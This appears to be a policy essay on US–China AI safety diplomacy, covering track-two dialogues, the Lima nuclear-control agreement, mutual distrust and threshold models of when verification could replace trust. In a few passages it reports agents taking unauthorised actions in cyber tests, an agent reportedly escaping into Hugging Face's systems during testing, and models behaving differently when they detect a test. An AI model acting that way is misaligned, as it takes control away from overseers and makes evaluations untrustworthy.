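The timing is consistent with unofficial dialogue having influenced the Lima meeting. In April 2024, seven months before that meeting, Brookings wrote that the two teams had already reached a common understanding that humans, not AI systems, must control and be responsible for the final decision to use nuclear weapons.

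Participants' claims about the dialogue's influence vary. In January 2025 Kahl described human control of nuclear launches as an area of agreement that had emerged in the talks, and said the team was proud that the presidents had endorsed it. He didn't say how the idea got from the experts to the presidents. Andrew Forrest, whose foundation helps pay for the dialogue, went further and traced the progress to the glossary. This seems unlikely, since a list of definitions isn't a policy, and a funder has an obvious reason to see results. Sun Chenghao of CISS is more modest, describing the Lima agreement as a consensus between the two leaders and track two as a "supplementary channel" that can eventually support official talks.

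MacCarthy and Schonander write that the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue helped lay the groundwork for the official talks in Geneva in May 2024, which they say focused on military uses of AI. In Singer and colleagues' quite different account of the meeting, the Americans brought technical experts to discuss the most extreme risks, while the Chinese brought foreign policy experts who wanted export controls lifted. Ryan Hass, who directs the China centre at Brookings and takes part in the dialogue, calls the Geneva meeting "shambolic". The unofficial talks perhaps helped persuade the two governments to meet, but after nine rounds they hadn't given the governments a common agenda.

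The Lima agreement has other good explanations. Kimmel mentions that the governments had a working group on nuclear command and control in 2024, so officials may have worked out the principle themselves. The promise was also easy to make, since few leaders would want to let a machine decide whether to start a nuclear war. And Biden, with two months left in office, had reason to want something to announce.

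Better evidence for the experts' influence would be a negotiator's account, an official memo that cites their work, or distinctive wording that first appeared in the dialogue and then in the agreement. Kahl, Forrest and Sun offer none of these in their public accounts. The dialogue probably made the agreement slightly easier to reach, because American officials could learn from it that well-connected Chinese scholars already accepted the principle. But the governments could probably have reached the agreement without the dialogue.

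Even if the experts deserve all the credit for the Lima agreement, it is far from a verified one. The presidents announced no way to check it, and Zheng calls it "largely symbolic". It also leaves out most of what AI might do in a nuclear crisis. For example, a human could make the final decision based on a false warning from an AI system. Sun thinks a complete ban on AI in nuclear command systems is unrealistic. He would go through the decision process step by step and look for red lines that both sides could accept.

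### Jay Kimmel's panel

Kimmel asked two groups of experts what official talks on AI could achieve. One was a group of seven former US officials who had taken part in official dialogues with China under Barack Obama, Trump or Biden. The other was a group of six people who work on AI safety and track-two dialogue.

Each person rated twelve possible topics from 1 to 5 on value and feasibility. Value meant the topic's importance for reducing serious risks from advanced AI. Feasibility meant the chance that official talks would lead to meaningful progress, given the many ways US–China dialogues fail. Kimmel took some topics from Siddiqui and colleagues' comparison of American and Chinese documents, and others from coverage of the new official dialogue.

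Both groups broadly agreed that cooperation on these topics would be valuable, although the track-two group saw them as more urgent. They differed much more over feasibility. The former officials put only two topics above 50 percent: nuclear risk, and using new AI models to find and fix weaknesses in open-source software. The track-two group was more optimistic about nearly every topic. When Kimmel combined value and feasibility, the leading topics were:

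- the risk that current or near-future models help someone make chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons
- biosecurity controls on models
- risks specific to non-state actors
- renewed talks on nuclear risk

The former officials have reasons for their pessimism. China suspended several military, law enforcement and climate dialogues after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House, visited Taiwan in 2022. During the 2023 spy balloon incident, the US defence secretary tried to use a hotline that the two militaries had set up for such crises, and the Chinese side didn't connect the call. People who work on track two don't have to make these arrangements survive a crisis. But officials who remember many failures may underrate a new subject on which the two countries' interests overlap.

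Thirteen people can't tell us much about what officials or experts in general think. Kimmel chose the former officials from his professional contacts, and the others from his contacts and referrals, so the groups may share his outlook or that of his contacts. The group of former officials included none from China, although what is feasible depends as much on Chinese officials as on American ones.

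A change in one person's rating could also move a topic across the 50 percent line. If that line is the middle of the scale, a topic that seven people rate at 2.86 on average falls just below it, but the average rises to 3.14 if one of them changes a 2 to a 4. It would therefore be unwise to make much of which two topics passed. The difference between the groups is more believable, because it appeared on nearly every topic and in the expected direction. It suggests that unofficial experts and former officials may agree about the dangers but disagree about what governments can do together. The ratings also concern progress in talks, which is much easier to achieve than an agreement with inspections.

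### The expertise–authority gap

Xiao describes an "expertise-authority gap" between the people who understand frontier models and the governments that make policy, which helps explain why agreement among experts often doesn't extend to governments. Xiao thinks both countries need more expertise inside government and more regular channels between policymakers and technical experts. After the May summit, Washington asked the public to comment on a planned US–China Board of Trade. Kimmel thinks it should take the same easy step for AI safety and ask which efforts would be less successful without the other country's government.

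The gap would be easier to close if scientists from the two countries could meet freely, but Xiao says their opportunities to do so are increasingly limited. They may worry that taking part will make future travel harder or cause political or regulatory trouble for their employers. She wants them to have safe places to talk, online or in third countries. In 2025 she also said that each new round of sanctions made the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue more difficult.

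Staff of frontier AI companies presumably have the most to lose by taking part, because their employers hold valuable secrets and depend on regulators' goodwill. If they stay away while security scholars keep meeting, the talks will continue without the people who know the most about the models.

Critics of track two often object that its Chinese participants aren't independent of their state. Tsinghua is a public university, and its dialogue with Brookings began with an approach to a former vice foreign minister. Chinese scholars also risk more than American ones by openly contradicting their government. When they tell Americans that China takes a danger seriously, they may just be repeating the official position.

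Chinese participants do have some freedom to disagree. Xiao has written that Beijing hasn't publicly set out a clear agenda for the new official talks, and members of the Chinese team have said openly that they disagree about whether human-level AI is near. But these are fairly safe things to say, and they don't show that a Chinese participant could reveal that a military programme had ignored its own safety rules.

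The usual reply is that closeness to the state is useful, because the talks are meant to reach people in power, and an outspoken critic whom nobody in Beijing listens to would be a poor messenger. AI Safety in China notes that Chinese experts' published views aren't official policy but do help shape the domestic debate. More than 20 Chinese experts contribute to the Brookings–Tsinghua project, according to Xiao, and they hold their own meetings between rounds, so the ideas reach more people than those who travel. The American team has ties to the state too, since Kahl, Edelman and Hass have all worked in government. Chan thinks talks also need a "green light from the top in China", which unofficial participants can't give themselves.

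The reply works better as a defense of holding the meetings than as a reason to treat what is said in them as evidence. Participants who are close to the government are better at passing messages, but they are less independent sources. If a well-connected Chinese scholar tells an American colleague that a company in Hangzhou has tested its new model for dangerous biological capabilities, the American learns that someone in Beijing probably doesn't mind her hearing it. She would need to see the results to find out whether the company ran the tests and what they showed.

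## Why each government doubts the other's safety claims

Suppose a Chinese official, rather than a scholar, told American diplomats that the company in Hangzhou had tested its model and found nothing dangerous. The diplomats might distrust his motive and think he wanted to gain time or better access to chips. They might distrust Chinese competence and think he was sincere but the company's tests were poor. Or they might distrust the channel, because nobody in the room could answer a technical question and nobody in Beijing would answer a call if the model later caused an accident. Chinese officials could have the same doubts about a model from San Francisco.

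A government may doubt the other side's honesty or its competence, and the remedy depends on which. A better test won't reassure officials who expect the other side to lie about the results. Honest reporting does little to help if the other country's laboratories don't know how to test a model.

### Motive

American officials who doubt Chinese motives can point to an agreement made during Xi's 2015 state visit. Both governments promised not to conduct or knowingly support hacking to steal trade secrets with the intent of giving companies a competitive advantage. Kimmel calls the agreement short-lived and unenforceable. Its wording was part of the problem, because a breach depended partly on what the thief's government knew and intended. An investigator might trace stolen files to a computer in Shanghai, but neither country trusts the other to judge intent. A promise not to "knowingly" help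 terrorists misuse AI would have the same weakness.

A more recent complaint is that Chinese companies copy American models by distillation. After Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026, people in Washington argued about whether Chinese companies had done this. According to Xiao, Bessent then floated sanctions against Chinese AI companies, and China's Commerce Ministry complained of double standards and "AI hegemonism". Even if the accusation is true, it is weak evidence about whether Xi would keep a promise to Trump, though it is better evidence about whether Beijing would make Chinese companies keep one.

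Some accusations about chips are harder to interpret. Business Standard's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips* describes a post in which former OpenAI researcher Will DePue said DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax and Ant Group had developed their latest models on Nvidia's Blackwell chips. American rules bar exporting these chips to China. But until November 2026 Chinese companies could rent chips in other countries, so using Blackwells wasn't necessarily a breach.

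Beijing's main evidence about American motives is the chip controls. The US Commerce Department released its latest rule on 16 November 2026, three days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. The rule restricts how much computing power Chinese companies can rent abroad and requires licences to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. According to National Law Review, chips already in a foreign data centre can fall under the rule if the owner starts renting enough of them to Chinese companies. Data centres that already do this have 90 days to get a licence. Before the rule, the think tank IFP expected China to get nearly a third of its advanced computing power from rented foreign data centres by the end of 2027, and another 7 percent from smuggled chips, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs force Xi Jinping to weigh response before Trump summit*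 (2026).

BIS says the rule only stops companies from getting around existing limits, but China's foreign ministry said it "runs counter to the consensus reached between the two sides". The Business Times describes a tacit understanding that Washington would hold off on new technology restrictions while China kept supplying critical minerals. US officials had already complained that too few rare earth magnets were arriving. Each government can therefore say the other broke the understanding first, and because it was tacit, there is no written agreement to check their claims against.

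Dong, a scholar at Tsinghua, thinks the American vocabulary of AI safety partly serves the competition between the two countries. Dong sees terms such as "safety case" and "responsible scaling" as having become "tools of industrial policy" that shield certain companies, control access to markets and make export controls sound respectable. Dong's main example is the limited release of Claude Mythos, in which access depended more on geopolitical camp than on safety record.

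This pattern doesn't reveal Anthropic's motive, because a company that sincerely feared hackers would probably also start with customers it knew in friendly countries. Dong accepts that the risks are real. The underlying complaint is that outsiders can't tell a precaution from a trade barrier when Americans use the same words to justify both.

Xiao reports that China's national vulnerability database identified what it called a backdoor (a hidden way into a computer system) in Claude, and that Alibaba then banned the model's internal use. The flaw would be evidence of hostile intent if someone put it there on purpose, but only of carelessness if it was an ordinary bug. The United States has restricted imports of advanced Chinese humanoid robots and internet-connected power inverters on similar grounds. Both countries have companies that would gain from banning the other's products.

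### Competence

American doubts about Chinese competence have probably weakened since 2024. Singer (2026), in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, says both sides now recognize that extreme risks matter. He points to the Shanghai AI Lab, a research institute that developed its own tests for such risks. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, said the results were similar to his company's. His opinion carries some weight because Anthropic campaigns for tighter chip controls and gains little by flattering Chinese researchers. But the lab's skill doesn't show how carefully Moonshot or DeepSeek test their models.

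Chinese officials can cite plenty of failures by American models. Dong mentions an August 2026 report in which Britain's AI Security Institute described 19 unauthorised actions by agents running on Anthropic and OpenAI models during controlled cyber tests. The actions caused no known harm. Xiao mentions an OpenAI agent that reportedly escaped during testing into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and says that an open Chinese model from Z.ai helped contain it. Reports like these lower confidence in the models but can raise confidence in the testers, because a tester who publishes embarrassing results is probably fairly honest.

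The American government may also find it hard to vouch for its companies. Trump's executive order of June 2026 sets up a voluntary framework in which developers give federal agencies up to 30 days' access to their most capable models before release. The order disclaims mandatory licensing. Brookings notes that it doesn't directly mention testing and doesn't make clear how it relates to CAISI's existing evaluation agreements with five developers. If an American official says a new model is safe, a Chinese official could reasonably ask who tested it and whether the company could have refused.

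### The channel

American and Chinese officials held their first government talks on AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Radio Free Asia's *US, Chinese officials head to Geneva for AI talks* reported that a senior White House official had said beforehand that the talks would focus on risk and safety, especially for advanced systems, and weren't meant to produce any particular result. The two sides issued no joint statement and held no second round in the following two years. According to Singer, the American technical experts and the Chinese foreign policy experts expected different conversations.

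The Chinese account partly supports this. According to the Foreign Ministry's summary, translated by the newsletter Geopolitechs, the Chinese delegation also included people from the science ministry, the industry ministry and the internet regulator. The White House's *Statement from NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks* (2024) lists the same bodies, so the Chinese didn't send only diplomats. But the diplomat in charge of relations with North America led the Chinese delegation, while two technology officials led the American one. A list of ministries also doesn't show how much the delegates knew about frontier models.

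At the meeting, the Chinese delegation protested against American restrictions, and the Americans raised the misuse of AI, "including by the PRC". China-US Focus' *China and the United States Begin Official AI Dialogue* (2024) reports that the Chinese also proposed joint AI research. Beijing may have seen this as a fair test of whether the Americans were sincere about shared risks, but American officials resist such projects for the same reason they restrict chips.

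Governments can also have reasons to attend talks without wanting an agreement. Before the Geneva meeting, Tong Zhao of the Carnegie Endowment told the South China Morning Post (2024) that China hoped to gain insight and influence, and to look like a responsible power. Kimmel thinks both governments may want to talk but do nothing, and American critics of the talks fear that China uses long negotiations to stall. Chinese commentators are just as suspicious. The Chinese state media outlet Global Times reported in *China, US engage in in-depth, professional and constructive exchanges on AI* (2024) that Lü Xiang of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences took American officials' remarks around the meeting as a sign that the hardliners wouldn't change.

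American officials also worry that China will cut off contact when they need it most, as it did when it suspended the talks in 2022 and didn't connect the hotline call in 2023. Kimmel describes similar breaks in contact after NATO bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and after an American surveillance plane collided with a Chinese jet. Beijing presumably saw the suspensions as proper responses to American provocation. But it could also see an AI accident as a provocation, and then it might not respond on the incident channel the two governments agreed on in September 2026.

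Beijing's doubts are more about who controls the channel. In Geneva, the Chinese side wanted the United Nations to be the main forum for AI governance. Since then, each country has built up its own institutions. Brookings reports that 29 countries signed the agreement to establish China's World AI Cooperation Organization in July 2026, and that Pax Silica, an American-led group for securing chip and AI supply chains, has 24 signatories. The timing of American restrictions also adds to Beijing's doubts, as the November rule came out when the two countries were about to hold their first new talks on AI safety.

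### Why statements change so little

Bayes' rule shows how much a piece of evidence should change a belief. Suppose American officials think there is a 30 percent chance that China would comply with an AI agreement, and Chinese leaders then declare that they take the danger very seriously. Suppose also that 90 percent of states that would comply would make this declaration, but so would 70 percent of states that would cheat, because the declaration is easy to make. Hearing it should then raise the American estimate only to about 36 percent. These numbers are invented, and Chinese officials could make the same calculation about the United States.

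Imagine 100 states in China's position. Thirty would comply, and 27 of those make the declaration. Seventy would cheat, and 49 of those make it too. So 76 states make the declaration, and 27 of them would comply:

0.9 × 0.3 / (0.9 × 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.7) = 0.27 / 0.76 ≈ 0.36

The declaration raises the estimated chance that China will comply from 0.3 to only 0.36. Suppose instead that China makes a sacrifice that 60 percent of compliers would make but only 10 percent of cheats would. Starting again from 0.3, 18 compliers and 7 cheats out of 100 governments would make it, so the estimate rises to 18/25, or 0.72. The table shows two more cases.

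| What American officials see | Share of compliers | Share of cheats | Chance of compliance afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese scientists sign a joint statement | 90% | 85% | 0.31 |
| Chinese leaders declare their concern | 90% | 70% | 0.36 |
| China takes a costly act | 60% | 10% | 0.72 |
| China could have taken the costly act but didn't | 40% | 90% | 0.16 |

The scientists' statement has the smallest effect because a Tsinghua professor would sign it if she believed it, and she might believe it whether or not her government would obey a rule. More statements don't help much. Seven declarations by Chinese leaders would raise the chance that their government would obey a rule to about 0.71 if each were independent evidence, but a government that made the first one insincerely would readily repeat it.

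The chance of Chinese compliance needed to justify signing an agreement depends on what the United States could gain or lose. If it would gain one unit from an agreement that both countries kept, and lose two from one that only it kept, it should sign only if the chance of Chinese compliance is above two-thirds. In this example, the costly act would be enough to justify signing, but the declaration wouldn't.

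Experts could still have a large indirect effect. If they convinced Chinese leaders that a dangerous model threatened China itself, the leaders would have their own reason to comply, and 0.3 would be too low. But American officials would have to know that the leaders had changed their minds, and a declaration would be poor evidence of that.

### Which acts were costly

Even an expensive step is evidence that a government is complying only if a cheating government would be less willing to take it.

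Most of the costly steps the two governments have taken so far have been about trade. In 2025 China restricted shipments of rare earths, and the United States delayed a major expansion of export controls as part of a one-year truce, according to The Wire China's *The Chokepoint Race* (2025). China also suspended a ban on exporting critical minerals to the United States. Both governments gave something up, but they did so in exchange for each other's concessions, and a state that planned to cheat on AI safety would have made the same trade.

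China's restraint after the November rule is also hard to interpret. Its Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures, but Xi welcomed Trump warmly in Shenzhen, and the Chinese account of the meeting included a promise of more cooperation on AI. Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, explains the restraint in NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War* by saying that China badly needs to prevent further export controls.

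With the November rule, Washington risked ending the truce. GZERO Media's *The Trump-Xi summit can't escape the fallout of Nvidia's spygate* describes the rule partly as an attempt to calm a public outcry over Nvidia's sales to companies suspected of diverting chips to China. Whatever the reason, the rule is evidence that the United States will take risks to protect its lead, and it doesn't help Beijing predict whether Washington would keep a safety agreement.

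There are few possible examples of either government giving something up for safety. Both countries signed the Bletchley Declaration at the first AI Safety Summit in 2023 and promised to keep humans in control of nuclear weapons, but neither step required them to give up much. Anthropic presumably gave up some revenue by limiting the release of Mythos, but the company isn't the American government, and the limits look to Dong like a way of controlling the market.

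The Trump administration's embargo on Anthropic's latest models is a better candidate, because the administration imposed it on a leading American company. Cameron Kerry of Brookings wrote in July 2026 that the embargo had damaged the administration's hopes of exporting American AI. But Beijing could easily see it as one more export control.

A government's safety measure would be more convincing if it had no obvious commercial or strategic benefit. For example, Beijing could stop Moonshot from publishing a model that had failed a biology test, and make the test result public. Washington could keep a dangerous American model away from American customers as well as foreign ones. Public examples of either government doing something like this are hard to find.

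### Chips for safety

Some people favour the bargain that Sheehan warns against, in which the United States loosens its chip controls and China commits to stronger safety measures. Singer says the United States rejected this idea in 2024 and should reject it again.

Domino Theory, a news site, sets out both sides of the argument over whether the US should ease its chip export controls in exchange for a safety pact with China. Sebastian Mallaby of the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, wants Washington to consider the trade. He calls the controls "an act of aggression" and says they didn't prevent China from building powerful AI, so the US shouldn't treat them as non-negotiable. Washington has already compromised a little without a safety pact by approving limited exports to China of the H200, one of Nvidia's most powerful chips, in January 2026. Paul Triolo, a partner at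 the consultancy DGA Group, argues more narrowly that tightening the controls and publicly describing Chinese progress as theft will make technical talks about safety harder.

Chris McGuire, who worked on the export controls under Biden and is at the Council on Foreign Relations, thinks China sees the American wish for talks as a chance to extract concessions. He would combine narrow safety talks with tighter controls, so that a larger lead gives the United States time to write the rules it thinks best and push China to adopt them. Anthropic argues that if Chinese models catch up, companies in both countries will rush their releases and both governments will hesitate to regulate. The controls hold back Anthropic's Chinese competitors, although its argument could still be right. Bessent also doubts the two countries would be having the same discussions if China were ahead.

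Mallaby's claim that the export controls failed is too simple. Dexter Roberts of the Atlantic Council, another American think tank, told The Business Times that they upset Beijing more than practically anything except perhaps Taiwan. China would have little reason to want them gone if they made little difference. But McGuire and Bessent don't explain why China would accept rules from a country trying to keep it behind. Kimmel observes that China appears to be racing for nuclear parity instead of negotiating limits from a weaker position, and thinks this is a better guide to what it will do in AI than the history of arms control.

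Rewarding a promise also makes it less informative, because more cheats will make it. If the offer of chips led 95 percent of compliers and 90 percent of cheats to promise to test their models, the promise would raise the estimated chance of compliance from 0.3 to only 0.31. Loosening the controls would be a sacrifice for the United States, so it might increase Chinese trust more than a Chinese promise would increase American trust.

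The two sides would also be exchanging very different things. A Chinese company could quietly stop its safety tests once the chips were in China, and the United States couldn't take the chips back. Beijing would have to worry that the administration that lifted the controls, or a later one, would restore them.

Kimmel would keep export controls in the economic talks, where the two governments already discuss them, and limit the AI talks to safety. The two will be hard to separate, because Bessent announced the plan for AI talks in May and, according to VOA's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced SI chips*, his department and the National Security Council directed the work on the November rule.

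## Whether verification can stand in for trust

An American official who doubts that China would keep a promise about AI could try to improve relations first and leave AI agreements for later. She could also ask for inspections, so that less depends on the promise, or stop asking for promises and concentrate on making American models safer. Xiao, Dong and Sheehan each recommend something close to one of these options. A Chinese official would have the same choice.

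### Three answers to distrust

Xiao asks for some political confidence first because she thinks politics is a bigger obstacle to the official talks than technology. She also thinks distrust is dangerous in itself. If an AI system malfunctions and raises a false alarm, a distrustful government may take it for a deliberate attack and retaliate.

*Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations*, from Perry World House, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, makes a similar point about arms control in general. It argues that both sides have to be seriously open to a deal, at least in principle, before it makes sense to ask how anyone would enforce it.

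Dong, who works at the same Tsinghua centre as Xiao, thinks cooperation should come before rebuilding trust. The Cold War superpowers used seismic monitoring, satellite images and on-site inspections to check on each other without waiting for trust. Dong wants scientists to start building the equivalent for AI, so that governments will need less trust. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), a report on how states could check each other's AI development, gives the usual reason for wanting this, which is that states may refuse to limit their own AI if they can't trust others to do the same.

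Dong expects governments to keep arguing, even with verification, about where to put the red lines and where the test data came from. AI models also change quickly and may behave differently when they detect a test, so the checking would have to be continuous.

Sheehan's "AI safety in parallel" treats a binding agreement as a bonus. But he wants each country to know something about the other's precautions, because leaders will otherwise assume the other side is sacrificing safety to win the race. He would even share some safety techniques with a rival, reasoning that if a technique made models 25 percent safer and only 2 percent more capable, Americans should probably want their adversaries to use it.

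The three positions conflict less than they seem to. Xiao writes mostly about what gets governments to reach an agreement, and Dong about what would let them rely on it afterwards. Scientists can work on verification methods while relations are bad, but inspectors still need a government's permission to enter the country. Sheehan's advice is for the period before any agreement exists.

### How much trust a state needs

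In *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* (2003), the political scientist Andrew Kydd treats trust as a belief that the other side would rather return cooperation than exploit it. A state cooperates if this belief is strong enough. The model below uses a similar threshold, but all its numbers are invented for illustration.

Suppose a state has to decide whether to restrain its most dangerous AI development under an agreement with a rival. It values the possible results as follows:

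- 10 if both states restrain themselves
- −20 if it restrains itself while the rival cheats and gets away with it
- *r* if it ignores the agreement and races openly
- *r* − 1 if it restrains itself, catches the rival cheating in time, and then joins the race slightly late

Let *q* be the chance that the rival complies, and *d* the chance of catching a cheat in time. The state should restrain itself if

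10*q* + (1 − *q*)[*d*(*r* − 1) + (1 − *d*)(−20)] ≥ *r*

The left side is the state's expected payoff from restraint. With probability *q* it gets 10, and otherwise it gets an average of the two payoffs from facing a cheat. If racing is worth 2 and there are no inspections, the condition becomes 10*q* − 20(1 − *q*) ≥ 2, so *q* must be at least 22/30, or about 0.73. Since nobody would catch a cheat, *q* measures trust in the strict sense.

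*r* falls if the government comes to share the experts' view that racing is dangerous, and *d* rises if it gets good inspections. Inspections may also have downsides, which are subtracted from the left side whether or not the rival complies.

| Situation | Value of racing (*r*) | Chance of catching a cheat (*d*) | Cost of inspection | Lowest acceptable *q* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither shared view nor inspections | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0.73 |
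| Shared view that racing is dangerous | −5 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Inspections | 2 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.39 |
| Both | −5 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.20 |
| Both, with costly inspections | −5 | 0.8 | 3 | 0.36 |
| Costly inspections without the shared view | 2 | 0.8 | 3 | 0.62 |

The American officials imagined earlier, who put the chance of Chinese compliance at 30 percent, would refuse an agreement that rested on the shared view alone or on inspections alone, but would accept one that had both if the inspections had few drawbacks for them. Even perfect inspections with no drawbacks wouldn't bring the threshold to zero, because the state loses a little time whenever it has to catch a cheat and start racing. With *r* at 2 and *d* at 1, *q* would still have to be at least 0.11.

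The value of racing here is the government's own estimate. Even if every scientist in both countries thinks racing is worth −5, a government that thinks it is worth 2 still has a threshold of 73 percent without inspections. A government that expects to win may put the value higher. At 5, it would need to be 83 percent sure that its rival would comply, and above 10 it would prefer racing to mutual restraint, so no inspections could persuade it to sign. Each country also has its own estimates, and both have to reach their thresholds. The United States is ahead, so it may well find racing more attractive than China does.

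In terms of the model, Xiao mainly wants to raise *q*, and Dong wants to raise *d*. Sheehan looks for precautions that don't depend on either. If a country would benefit from protecting its AI models from theft even if its rival did nothing, it can protect them whatever it believes about the rival. The model matters for precautions that a country would take only if its rival took them too.

### Whether the rival would cheat

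So far *q* has been a fixed number, but inspections also give the rival a reason to comply. The more the rival could gain by cheating, the stronger that reason must be, and people who model the AI race disagree about how much it could gain.

On one view, US-Chinese competition over AI is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) models a country's security as its own AI capability minus its rival's, with the rival's weighted by how intense the rivalry is. In this model, safety work that slows a country down always makes it less secure, so both countries do as little of it as they can. This measure of security leaves out the shared danger, so a government that used it would race even if it fully agreed with the scientists' statements.

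Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that a race to superintelligence, AI that far exceeds people at almost everything, is a trust dilemma. In their example, each state gets a payoff of 10 if both cooperate and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. Racing is better only if the rival also races, so a state should cooperate if it thinks there is at least a one-in-nine chance that its rival will.

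Their argument starts from the reason people give for racing, which is that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage. If so, a rival might go to war to stop the project, and losing control of the system would put its owner in terrible danger. An advantage that large would also require very rapid progress, which is when they think control is most likely to fail.

This is a good reply to someone who wants to race because superintelligence would be so powerful. But it works only if leaders take the danger as seriously as the power, and even that may not be enough. Katzke and Futerman imagine an American government that sees a 10 percent chance of losing control of its own superintelligence, and a 20 percent chance that China will build one if America doesn't. If that government considers a Chinese superintelligence as bad as losing control, it will build its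 own.

Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, accepts that a country can gain by cheating secretly and asks how much monitoring would deter it. In Gan's example, a leading country and a follower agree to pause frontier development. Each gets 2.5 if both pause, 1.0 if they race, and 3.2 if it secretly advances and the other does nothing. If monitors catch the cheater in time, the other country restarts its programme and the cheater gets 1.0. If the probability of timely detection is *p*, cheating is worth 3.2 − 2.2*p* on average, which equals the 2.5 from pausing when *p* is about 0.32. A one-in-three chance of timely detection would therefore deter a government that did this calculation.

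However, a state needs much better monitoring to protect itself than to deter a rival that calculates in this way. At Gan's 32 percent, a rival that cheated anyway would succeed about two times in three. In the threshold model, with *r* at 2, a *d* of 0.32 lowers the required *q* only from 0.73 to 0.66. The state still has to believe that its rival values the outcomes roughly as Gan does and isn't reckless or badly informed. To be 90 percent sure of catching a cheat, the state would need about six times as much monitoring, which is more than either country in the example would be willing to pay for.

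Monitors also have to detect a violation early enough for a response, and in Gan's model they have less time as the pause goes on. The follower starts six months behind and would need 12 months to overtake a paused leader. But both countries keep installing chips during the pause, so after two years the follower would need less than six months. The monitors therefore have to work faster, which costs more, and after about 19 months the agreement is no longer worth the cost. If both countries also commit to the same safety research and verify it, the agreement can last about 25 months. If monitoring cost half as much, the agreement could last about 32 months, and if monitoring cost twice as much, the countries could never have made the agreement.

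These dates aren't forecasts. Gan says some of the values aren't based on evidence. The example also treats overtaking the paused leader as decisive, although in the same simulation the leader restarts on schedule and still finishes first. But any pause that lets computing power grow has this problem. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) likewise warns that agreements based only on verification would become unstable if important states thought a party might suddenly break out.

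### What inspectors would learn

Gan counts only the resources that monitoring uses, but a state may worry much more about what the inspectors see. Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that this worry is the main reason states seldom agree to limit their weapons, even though an agreement would save both sides a lot of money.

Coe and Vaynman dispute the usual explanation for why arms control is rare, which is that each side fears secret cheating. They argue that a state can easily show it isn't cheating by letting the other side look. In their model, if inspections revealed only whether a state was complying, some level of inspection would always make a deal possible, however tempting it was to cheat. But an inspector who checks a military base for banned weapons may also learn how best to attack the base.

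Inspections have to reveal enough to deter cheating, but not so much that the inspecting side would rather exploit what it learns than keep the deal. If even the least intrusive inspection that would catch cheating reveals too much, no deal will work.

Coe and Vaynman's starkest example is Iraq. It had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996, though it planned to resume them once sanctions ended. It still obstructed the most intrusive inspections. The two argue that Saddam Hussein's government did this because it expected the United States to use the inspections to help overthrow it, not because it was hiding weapons. The inspections that did take place never convinced the rest of the world that the programmes had ended for good, which contributed to the 2003 war.

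A Chinese AI company could find itself in a similar position. Suppose the two governments agree to limit the computing power used to train a model, and American inspectors ask to visit a data centre near Hangzhou. The company is well below the limit, but some of its chips are smuggled Nvidia processors. Inspectors counting the chips could also read the serial numbers, which Washington could use to trace the supplier. The company would have a good reason to keep the inspectors out even though it had kept to the agreement, and American officials would suspect it of exceeding the limit.

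This also makes it harder for a state to prove itself trustworthy by accepting inspections. *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* argues that risky gestures can reassure the other side if trustworthy states are more willing than others to take risks for cooperation. Opening a data centre to a rival seems to be such a gesture, but if honest states also refuse because they have other secrets to protect, a refusal is weak evidence of cheating.

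American companies have different secrets because they are ahead, and a rival could learn more from them about building a better model. Anyone who copies a model's weights has the model, whereas a nuclear inspector can't leave with a warhead. Inspection of AI could therefore take away the advantage that the agreement was supposed to leave in place for the inspected state.

Coe and Vaynman expect the problem to be worse for a closed state, where the government controls the press and the military runs the sites that inspectors would visit. This suggests China would find inspections harder to accept than the United States would. But private companies do most of the frontier work in both countries, so the difference may be smaller for AI than for missiles.

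The threshold model counts this exposure as a loss from inspection. A loss of 3 raises the lowest acceptable *q* from 0.20 to 0.36 for a government that shares the experts' view. If the loss were above 5.6, the government would do better with no inspections. In practice, the loss would tend to rise with *d*, because inspectors who see more are more likely both to catch cheating and to learn things unrelated to it.

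Better instruments might weaken that link, but many of them don't exist yet. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, point out that greater access, such as physical inspections of data centres, can often make up for missing technology. That access can help catch cheating, but it also puts a state's secrets at greater risk, because inspectors inside a building could learn more than an instrument that reports only one number would reveal.

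States can avoid the problem when their own intelligence services can see enough from outside. Coe and Vaynman note that the great powers limited large warships between the world wars because they could check the limits by espionage. But a forbidden training run is harder for a spy to recognise than a battleship.

### Civilian and military AI

In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) ask which technologies create the worst conflict between transparency and security. Almost every military technology has civilian uses, so they compare technologies by how easily an observer can tell the military uses from the civilian ones and how widely armies and businesses use each technology. Inspectors need more access when the two kinds of use look alike, and that access exposes more secrets when the technology is widely used.

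| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| Military use is easy to recognise | Long-range missiles since 1970: few obstacles to agreements | Warships and aircraft: agreements with limited inspections or none |
| Military use is hard to recognise | Nuclear technology: agreements with intrusive inspections | Cyber weapons, drones, satellites since 1970: almost no agreements |

They sorted 24 weapons technologies this way, some of which changed groups over time. Five ended up in the bottom right corner, which they call the "dead zone". Countries signed only one agreement on any of those five, the Biological Weapons Convention, and it has serious verification problems.

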